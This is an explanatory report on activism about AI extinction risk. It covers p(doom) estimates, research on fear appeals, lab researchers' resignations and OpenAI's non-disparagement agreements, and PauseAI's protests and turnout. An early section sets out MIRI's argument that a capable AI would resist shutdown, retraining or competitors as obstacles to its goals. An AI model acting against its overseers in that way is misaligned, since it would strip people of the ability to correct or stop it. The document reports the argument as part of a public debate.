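# Public activism about AI extinction risk: protests, resignations, psychological costs and public reception

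## What AI risk activists claim, and how psychological cost can be measured

Activists concerned about AI extinction risk protest, resign from their jobs or run publicity campaigns because they think advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Researchers and philosophers had argued about that possibility for years, mostly among themselves, before it became a public cause in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That March, as Morgan (2026) recounts in the magazine *UnHerd*, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed a letter asking companies to pause AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should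 be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The claim

Activists say that a few companies are trying to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every task), that nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its developers or users intend), and that it could therefore kill everyone. The psychology preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* notes that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft AI have all publicly stated that they intend to build superintelligence. The dispute is over whether anyone knows how to align it and whether it could kill everyone.

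*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, sets out the argument. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting a very large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its goals line by line. Good behaviour in training does not reveal what the system will pursue once it is far more capable. A system that can carry out long projects must also be good at getting round obstacles, and people who might switch it off, retrain it or compete with it for resources are obstacles to almost any goal. The system needs no malice to act against them. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about losing but still plays to win, whatever its opponent says.

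Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that such machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. MIRI answers that they would not need one, since a system that has been shut down cannot finish its task. The disagreement is therefore about whether training will produce a system that holds on to goals its makers did not intend. Nobody can settle this by inspecting a superintelligence, because none exists, and informed people's estimates of the odds differ enormously.

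### What a p(doom) is

They often state those odds as a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, usually extinction or permanent loss of human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. MIRI's research leadership would say over 90% if governments do not intervene, while LeCun has said less than 0.01%.

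A probability over ten years is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly figure. If the risk is the same every year, call it r, then the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r)^10. A 10% risk over the decade means that this chance is 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105. That is roughly 1% a year. The period matters as much as the headline number. Hinton has also spoken of a 10% chance within 20 years, which is about 0.5% a year. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median researcher gave 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, or about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's number looks like twice the survey's and is, per year, some twenty times as high. (The constant rate is only a convenience. People who hold these views mostly expect the danger to bunch around the years in which superintelligence arrives.)

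These figures are judgments rather than measurements, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and the same person can give very different answers. Hinton told one audience in 2024 that his own view was above 50%, and that he gives the lower range after allowing for the opinions of others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who gave estimates before and after a public lecture event at Harvard University. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their confidence in their own answers beforehand averaged 2.72 out of 5. They may well have learned something, but a six-point shift at one event suggests that their estimates did not have a firm basis.

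It is also unclear how many AI researchers share the activists' priorities. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. Activists' opponents can fairly cite this against any suggestion that the whole field is terrified. But it does not show that the other 97% think the risk is negligible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

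Axios explains that inside an AI lab, "a 10% risk" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but outsiders hear odds at which almost nobody would board a plane.

### Four kinds of action

People who take the claim seriously have acted on it publicly in four main ways: resigning, protesting legally, breaking the law openly and nonviolently, and campaigning through the media.

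Only insiders can resign in protest. They lose their salary and their influence over the work, but they gain credibility, because someone who gives up a well-paid job is hard to accuse of warning about AI for the money.

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, uses lawful protest to call for a pause in the development of the most capable models. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Stop the AI Race, the campaign of the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, organises marches for a conditional pause, in which each leading lab would promise to stop developing stronger models if the others credibly did the same. Pull the Plug, a newer group in Britain, asks for ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used. Hunger strikes on a pavement are generally legal too, but they are far harder on the body than a march.

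Stop AI, founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, seeks a permanent ban on superintelligence through civil disobedience. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, accepting arrest. Media campaigns range from open letters and videos to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. These campaigns reach the most people and require little of them, so any harm done by the message itself is most likely to appear among their audiences.

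### What would count as a psychological cost

People who believe that they and their children may be dead in ten years can be expected to feel afraid, and that fear alone is not an illness. Psychological costs are more serious: persistent anxiety, sleeplessness or low mood, trouble working or looking after oneself, broken relationships, or drastic decisions made in despair. Protesters may also have to cope with arrest, ridicule, hunger and quarrels within their group. Bystanders who could be affected include people who merely come across the message, activists' families, and lab employees, who may come to feel threatened.

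The evidence for such costs varies a great deal in quality. From strongest to weakest, it runs roughly like this:

1. a clinician's diagnosis, or a score on a validated symptom scale;
2. a survey of a representative sample;
3. therapists' reports about their patients;
4. what people say about themselves in posts and interviews;
5. what friends and colleagues say about them.

A symptom scale is a fixed set of questions that researchers have tested for consistency and checked against other measures. Two common scales are the GAD-7, which scores anxiety from 0 to 21, and the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27. Ideally, a researcher would give such scales to a representative sample, ask the same people about AI extinction risk, and follow them over time.

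*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) gives partial evidence on the psychological cost of worrying about AI extinction risk. It reports a survey of 3,270 adults in Germany, chosen to match the population by age, sex and region. People with more AI anxiety also had more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32). These correlations are moderate, and the first means that the two anxiety scores share about 12% of their variation. But the scale defines AI anxiety as worry about learning to use AI, losing work to it, its running out of control and humanoid robots. None of its 21 questions mentions extinction, so a software engineer who is comfortable with computers but expects AI to kill everyone could get a low score. At least one British scale does include existential concerns, so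 they can be measured.

Even a strong correlation between distress and belief in AI catastrophe doesn't show which came first. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a survey in which lonelier and more neurotic people took a gloomier view of AI's large-scale impact. The gloomy view may have made them lonely, but it seems at least as likely that unhappy people find it easier to believe in catastrophe. If so, counting distressed believers would overstate the harm done by the belief.

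Bad questions can invalidate a survey. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reported that 96% of its roughly 300 participants had a fear of death "in the context of rapid AI advancements". But one of the statements it used was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", which people could agree with for reasons unrelated to AI.

Selection is the main problem with sources lower in the ranking. Therapists are trained to tell grief from depression, but they see only people who seek help, so they can't say how many others are coping well. Activists who describe their own despair know what they feel better than anyone else does, but they also have an audience. They have reasons to show distress, to prove they are sincere, and reasons to hide it, to avoid being dismissed as unstable.

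Accounts by friends are weaker evidence still. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025. A fellow organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, told Morgan that he had seemed "really depressed" but also that he was "always very guarded". An adviser to the group wrote publicly of a mental health crisis. These impressions are sincere, but they were formed or voiced after something had gone wrong, by people who had not examined him. They are a reason to look for better evidence but cannot replace it.

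### Fear appeals and efficacy

Campaigners who say that AI may kill everyone are making what psychologists call a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Researchers have studied these since the 1950s, chiefly in campaigns about smoking, disease and road safety. The most influential account of why they sometimes fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, the outcome depends on how threat combines with efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the threat and that one can take it.

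Witte's later chapter, *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), describes the process in steps. A listener first judges how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they consider it no further. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who answers yes tries to control the danger, for instance by buying sunscreen after a warning about skin cancer. Someone who answers no tries to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or turning against whoever raised it. The level of threat determines how strong the reaction is, while efficacy determines whether it is directed at the danger or the fear. The chapter therefore predicts that high threat with low efficacy tends to produce avoidance or denial rather than action.

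One of Witte's examples shows why the model is hard to apply to activists. Witte writes that people who live beside a nuclear reactor and feel helpless may ignore it, deny that it could fail, or hold angry protests, and the chapter treats all three as ways of managing fear. To a member of PauseAI, however, protest is the recommended action. Under the model, whether marchers are controlling the danger or their own fear depends on whether they think marching works, which an observer cannot tell just by looking at the march.

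Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Appealing to Fear*, which pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals had a real but modest effect, shifting attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message scored at about the 61st percentile of those who got a milder one or none. Messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (d = 0.43) than messages without one (d = 0.21).

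The second of those numbers is still above zero, which counts against the strong form of the theory, that frightening people without offering a way out should backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high fear did no better than moderate fear. Specialists still disagree, and critics maintain that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and rarely work.

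A later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), is less encouraging for AI campaigners. It pooled 158 comparisons and found that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they could do it made no detectable difference. Anyone can sign a petition or join a march, so campaigners can easily assure people that they are able to act, but they struggle to give a good reason to think that these actions will stop a race between some of the richest companies in the world.

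A message's effect may also depend on its subject. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.06 for messages about the environment or society, which are surely closer to warnings about AI. The lower figure is based on only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no reliable difference between topics, so it would be rash to rely on it. But the 0.29 comes overwhelmingly from health messages, where people can protect themselves by acting alone, so it may not apply to warnings about AI.

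Nearly all of this research tests whether frightening messages persuade people, and little of it examines whether they cause harm. One clue about harm comes from Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers had measured it. That is more than three times the messages' average effect on attitudes and behaviour. These figures don't show how long the fear lasts.

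*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction from AI has not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and find nothing in the message that touches their own lives. Its authors work in advocacy and communications and want campaigners to talk about more concrete harms, so they are not neutral. Some activists have come to the same view from experience. Matthew Hall, who became leader of Stop AI in late 2025 and goes by Yakko, said he felt morally obliged to warn people, but that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down".

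## Researchers who left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026

Between May 2023 and February 2026, five researchers became known for the warnings they gave on leaving frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They gave quite different reasons for leaving, though news reports tend to treat them as a single group who quit because AI might kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Adler worried about the technology itself, whichever company built it. Jan Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo had both complaints. Mrinank Sharma's letter is so general that his objection is hard to identify.

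### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was 75 and, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. CNN reported that he said he had left to speak freely about the risks of AI, not because he wanted to criticise Google. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said "I'll miss him, and I wish him well!", according to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, and insisted that the company took a responsible approach.

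Extinction was only one of Hinton's worries. He told the New York Times that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI (Fortune, 2023), and he expected the technology to replace many jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds that Hinton had once thought human-level AI was decades away but no longer did. The amount of pay he gave up does not seem to be public. He probably risked less than the younger researchers who left, because he worked part-time and already had an established reputation. He has continued to warn about AI in talks and interviews since leaving.

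### Daniel Kokotajlo

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. In his previous job he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program that can do anything a human can) would arrive in 2050. By 2024 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and his p(doom), the probability that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, was 70%, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Sobat, introducing a later interview, described this as a 70% chance of extinction, which is a stronger claim.

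In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman seemed to agree, but little changed. He also said that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the approval of its joint safety board with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. In April 2024 Kokotajlo resigned, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human level.

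Extinction risk and company conduct are hard to separate as reasons for these departures. Someone who put the risk at 1% might have tolerated a safety board that rarely slowed anything down, while someone who put it at 70% would see the same board as a reason to leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo then refused to sign the company's exit papers, and this is why his departure mattered more than most.

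OpenAI's employees held their equity as units in a holding company called Aestas. The units vested over time, and vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good. But employees who left OpenAI had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, as OpenAI (2024) reminded one of them by letter.

OpenAI's release of claims went well beyond the usual promise not to sue. In paragraph 14, the employee promised, with no end date, to make no disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". In paragraph 10, the employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and accepted liability if any of them disclosed the terms. Paragraph 11 let OpenAI recover the equity and its legal costs from anyone who broke these promises.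 In return, paragraph 1 gave the employee the right to keep the units already earned.

The company could therefore take away departing employees' equity immediately if they refused to sign, or later if they signed and then spoke out.

Kelsey Piper of Vox, who broke the story in May 2024, wrote that the agreement forbade people to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed violated it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* includes the passage. The agreement's wording is a little narrower, with exceptions for court orders and for rights that workers cannot sign away, and an arbitrator might have allowed mild criticism. But hardly anyone would want to risk their savings to find out. Piper also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign, and had raised the possibility of excluding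 people from tender offers, the company-approved sales through which staff turn their units into cash.

Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million. On the forum LessWrong, where simeon_c proposed that donors should compensate him, he said that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity. By these figures, the family had about $2 million with the equity and about $300,000 without it. These numbers are rough, since he also said that the equity was hard to value, and Time put it at about $2 million. He wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he did not yet know what he would say.

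Other users debated whether the trade was worth it. One asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by donating the money. Another thought it clearly was, because Kokotajlo was a likely leader in AI safety, and nobody who had promised a leading AI company not to disparage it should hold that role. A third said that ordinary confidentiality agreements are common and mostly harmless, and that the real problem is secret promises not to criticise. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so giving up $1.7 million would not have left him completely free to speak.

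OpenAI changed course within a week of Piper's first report. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision. Vox then published documents from April 2023 that set up the holding company and gave it sweeping powers over equity. Business Insider pointed out that they bore Altman's signature. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

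Altman may have signed without reading every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court in a declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. This is one person's accusation, and Fortune (2025), which reported the declaration, notes that Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed agreements with non-disparagement clauses, and that it would not enforce those clauses. NBC Los Angeles (2024) quoted its apology, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". The release did not cover people whose agreements bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those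 released as "a majority" of past employees. A later tally, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, found only seven people who had publicly reported being free of the terms.

If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his units. Accounts in which he "walked away from $2 million" correctly describe the choice he faced, but he probably did not lose the money. The agreements also make it hard to tell whether people who left OpenAI before May 2024 without criticizing it were content or protecting their savings.

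In June 2024, Kokotajlo organised an open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let employees raise safety concerns anonymously. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge. Some critics, notably Platformer in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, faulted the signatories for being vague about what they had seen. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

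### Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever

Leike resigned in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which was less than a year old and worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said he was leaving because OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more to do. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

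Later reporting gave Leike's complaint some support. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. According to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, the team got about 1% to 2%, some of it on the oldest hardware. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued alignment research there, so he was rejecting OpenAI rather than the whole industry. The financial cost to him of leaving is not public.

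Sutskever left the same week, and Lichtenberg lists him among those who resigned over safety, but the evidence for that is thin. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and had raised alarms about powerful AI, but Getahun noted that Sutskever gave no reasons for leaving, and Nolan (2025) found that he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. His position at the company had also been unclear since the attempt to remove Altman failed, which alone could explain his departure. Safety may well have been a reason, but he has not said so, and he shouldn't be counted as someone who quit over extinction risk.

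### Steven Adler

Adler comes closest to the popular picture. He worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities and the control of AI agents, and left in mid-November 2024. "Honestly I'm pretty terrified by the pace of AI development these days," he wrote in a January 2025 post explaining his departure, which NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* quotes at length. When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would "even make it to that point".

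Adler called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. If that was true, moving to a more careful company would not have helped much, and he did not join one. By September 2025 he was an independent researcher with a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed in *Scaling Laws* how companies test their models and what regulators should do. Adler does not appear to have said what he lost by leaving.

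### Mrinank Sharma

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and left on 9 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. His work there covered the causes of sycophancy (chatbots' tendency to flatter their users) and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

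His resignation letter is the one most often reduced to a single phrase, "the world is in peril". But in the next sentence he wrote that the peril was "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", and that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example of either. These remarks could be a criticism of Anthropic, a comment on working life in general, or both. He did not write that he left because AI might cause human extinction.

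In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and remarked that public resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for their next company. PC Gamer mocked its four footnotes and closing poem in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Landymore's suspicion is reasonable in general but fits Sharma badly, as Landymore more or less concedes, because Sharma hoped to take a poetry degree. It fits Kokotajlo even less, since he put most of his family's money at risk before he had anything to advertise.

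### What leavers have said about strain

The five have said little about how they felt, and none of their statements mentions a diagnosis or trouble coping from day to day.

Hinton told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Adler spoke of fear, but in the same thread he called his time at OpenAI "a wild ride" and said he would miss many parts of it. Kokotajlo first told LessWrong readers not to worry, because his family was doing fine, but in a later reply he wrote that he did not know "whether the sacrifice was worth it" and was "a bit scared of media attention". Sharma wrote that he found himself continuously "reckoning with our situation". The four expressed almost no relief at leaving in what they published at the time.

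Some of this strain has little to do with extinction. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was still on his mind. Staff who stay can be unhappy too. In an internal survey that Landymore cites, one Anthropic employee described each day's work as a step towards losing their own job to AI.

These five are also an unusual sample, because they chose to explain their departures publicly. Some researchers leave without doing so. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, confined his criticism to an internal message. According to Landymore, he accused the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm.

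### Leaving or staying

Researchers who think their employer may be helping to cause a catastrophe can leave or stay. Leaving frees them to speak and withdraws their labour, while staying preserves whatever influence they have and keeps the safety work going.

Hinton left to speak freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he refused to sign its exit papers so that he could criticise the company later. William Saunders, a research engineer who quit OpenAI in February 2024 and signed the open letter, gave a reason closer to refusing to take part in the work. He said he "did not sign up for this attitude" of releasing things into the world and fixing them afterwards.

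Withdrawing labour makes most sense for people who make AI more capable, and of the five, only Hinton did that work. The other four worked on forecasting, alignment, safety testing and safeguards, so their employers lost people who worried about the risks and kept the people who were building the models. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. The departures were uncoordinated, "people sort of individually giving up" in his words, which left those who quit with little bargaining power.

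If somebody else would have done the work, as Hinton's "normal excuse" holds, then somebody else can also take over the job, and resigning will not slow the company much. Safety researchers have a different worry, that their replacement will care less or that there will be no replacement. After Leike left, OpenAI did not rebuild the Superalignment team but folded its work into other research.

In the posts announcing his exit, Leike also made the case for staying. "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed," he told OpenAI's employees. "I am counting on you." This was odd coming from someone who had just given up on changing the culture himself, though he may have thought that several hundred colleagues had a better chance than one team leader.

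The OpenAI cases suggest that insiders have limited influence. Kokotajlo took his concerns to the chief executive and saw little change, and Leike's team got a small fraction of the computing power the company had promised it. Even seats on the board were not enough. Lawfare observed that the failed attempt to remove Altman ended with the board's safety-focused members losing their positions. But most of this evidence comes from people who left. Someone who stays and quietly talks a company out of a dangerous release writes no resignation letter describing it, so such successes are bound to be underreported.

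Staying is also more useful if employees can speak openly. Lessig called them "an important line of safety defence" and argued that fear of retribution would keep them from speaking up. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline, but several of its current employees kept their names off the 2024 letter. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation.

By 2026, insiders had less need to hide their concerns. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That September, three Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly backed a departing colleague's warning while keeping their jobs. At least one former AI researcher, Michaël Trazzi, has turned to protest, going on hunger strike outside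 Google DeepMind in 2025.

Quitting did not guarantee a large audience either. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post, and roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts for Sharma's. These figures are only loosely comparable because Sharma's cover just the first 48 hours, and a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Still, a prominent safety researcher who resigned publicly before the autumn of 2026 could expect a few million views at best. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views.

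## PauseAI and the marches on AI company offices

Most people who worry about AI extinction risk do not work at a frontier lab and so cannot resign in protest, but they can sign petitions, write to politicians or demonstrate outside a lab's office. PauseAI, which calls itself the largest AI protest organisation, has organised such demonstrations since 2023.

### A campaign that began with a handful of people

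Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, stopped going to work at his database company in 2023 to campaign for a pause in AI development. His first protests drew fewer than ten people. The first one in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office, drew two. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that another campaigner had organised it and "I showed up". *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) records PauseAI protests around the world on 21 October 2023 and plans for another on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting an international AI safety summit.

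PauseAI has since become a federation of national chapters, with a separate organisation in the United States. The British chapter published an account of its work, *One year of PauseAI UK*, in 2026. The chapter cost about £100,000 a year to run, and the international body had paid for all of it until then. Much of its work was ordinary lobbying: an open letter signed by 63 politicians, a debate in Parliament, and training weekends for volunteers.

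### The rules and the reasons for them

PauseAI allows nothing illegal or disruptive at its protests. It treats property damage as violence, tells members not to claim that death is certain, and discourages hunger strikes.

The first rule suits the people PauseAI wants to attract. Many members of the British chapter had never campaigned before, and the chapter hopes to win over what it calls the "silent majority" who are not very politically active. Such people are unlikely to risk arrest, and a blocked road would probably annoy them. A group that has never broken the law can also approach politicians more easily. Activists who thought this approach too timid founded Stop AI.

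Activists who count a broken window as violence settle in advance whether property damage is acceptable. Leaving that question open could be dangerous, because someone who believes that billions of lives are at stake can easily justify a small crime, and then a slightly larger one.

The rule about certain death is partly about accuracy, since even very worried researchers disagree widely about the odds. It is also practical, because a person who is sure that everyone will die has no reason to march and may feel there is nothing left to lose. Miller stays just within the rule. He told Foot that a 10% chance of extinction without a pause was "somewhat optimistic", but also that he expected humanity to survive because people would see the danger and stop.

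PauseAI is less careful with its statistics. In a press release, the group quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies build superintelligence (PauseAI, 2026). The release cites no survey for this. The median answer in the 2023 expert survey was 5%, though respondents were not asked to assume that anyone would build superintelligence.

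Hunger strikes are legal, but they can injure the person fasting and put pressure on other supporters to prove that they care as much. Michaël Trazzi, who is not bound by PauseAI's rules, fasted outside Google DeepMind in 2025 and later organised marches.

### How many people marched

Estimates of attendance at the march through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026 vary widely. PauseAI, which organised the march with Pull the Plug, announced that more than 300 people had taken part. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, by a reporter who was there, estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the opening rally at 100. These four figures could all be right, because people join marches late and leave early. In Extinction Rebellion UK's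 *March Against the Machines* (2026), one of the group's volunteers remembered marching with "thousands", which is very hard to believe.

Attendance in San Francisco is less well documented. Stop the AI Race drew about 200 people on 21 March and, by one report, about 400 on 11 July. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's and put the crowd in the "low hundreds" (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026).

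In September, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days of Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Few of them joined street protests right away. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at the technology conference on 17 September.

The walkout of 20 October was meant to be much bigger. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August, called on people across the United States to leave work or class and demand a freeze on AI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one New York campus. There seems to be no national count. Crowds of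 25 to 50 at all 50 places would total 1,250 to 2,500 people, but this is a crude guess from two sites, and a few large rallies would make it much too low.

PauseAI's London march on 21 November is the one most likely to have drawn at least 1,000 people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at about 1,000 for what PauseAI called its largest rally to date, but this was a passing mention on a small AI news site two weeks later. A better source is Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report with photographs that the Turkish state news agency published on 22 November. It reported that "hundreds" of people walked from the BBC to Downing Street. "Hundreds" is the safer figure, though a reporter might also use it for a crowd of 900.

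*Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a report in the left-wing newspaper *Socialist Worker*, likewise gave attendance at a London march on 5 December as "hundreds". *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) described another march in the table without giving an attendance figure.

| Date (2026) | Place | Organisers | Demand | Turnout and who gave it |
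|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Lab chiefs should publicly support a pause | Over 300 (PauseAI); about 300 at peak (Transformer); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | About 200 (origin of figure unclear) |
| 11 July | San Francisco, OpenAI to Anthropic | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | About 400 (one report); "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
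| 15 September | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | Government should stop firms developing the next generation of AI | No figure (Foot) |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 18 September | San Francisco, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not named | Emergency response to the AI race | "Small but vocal" (Eastman) |
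| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | Freeze on AI development | No total; about two dozen at OpenAI (KQED); dozens at SUNY Purchase (News 12) |
| 21 November | London, BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI | Stricter regulation and a halt to advanced AI | "Hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı); about 1,000 (Mills) |
| 5 December | London, BBC to Downing Street | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Democratic control and regulation of AI | "Hundreds" (Royle; Mills) |

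PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people who attended in February would become about 700 by 21 November, so "hundreds" would be on trend and 1,000 would be above it. But the February figure overstates PauseAI's own turnout, because the group says the two main groups were equally represented, so perhaps half of those 300 people came for Pull the Plug.

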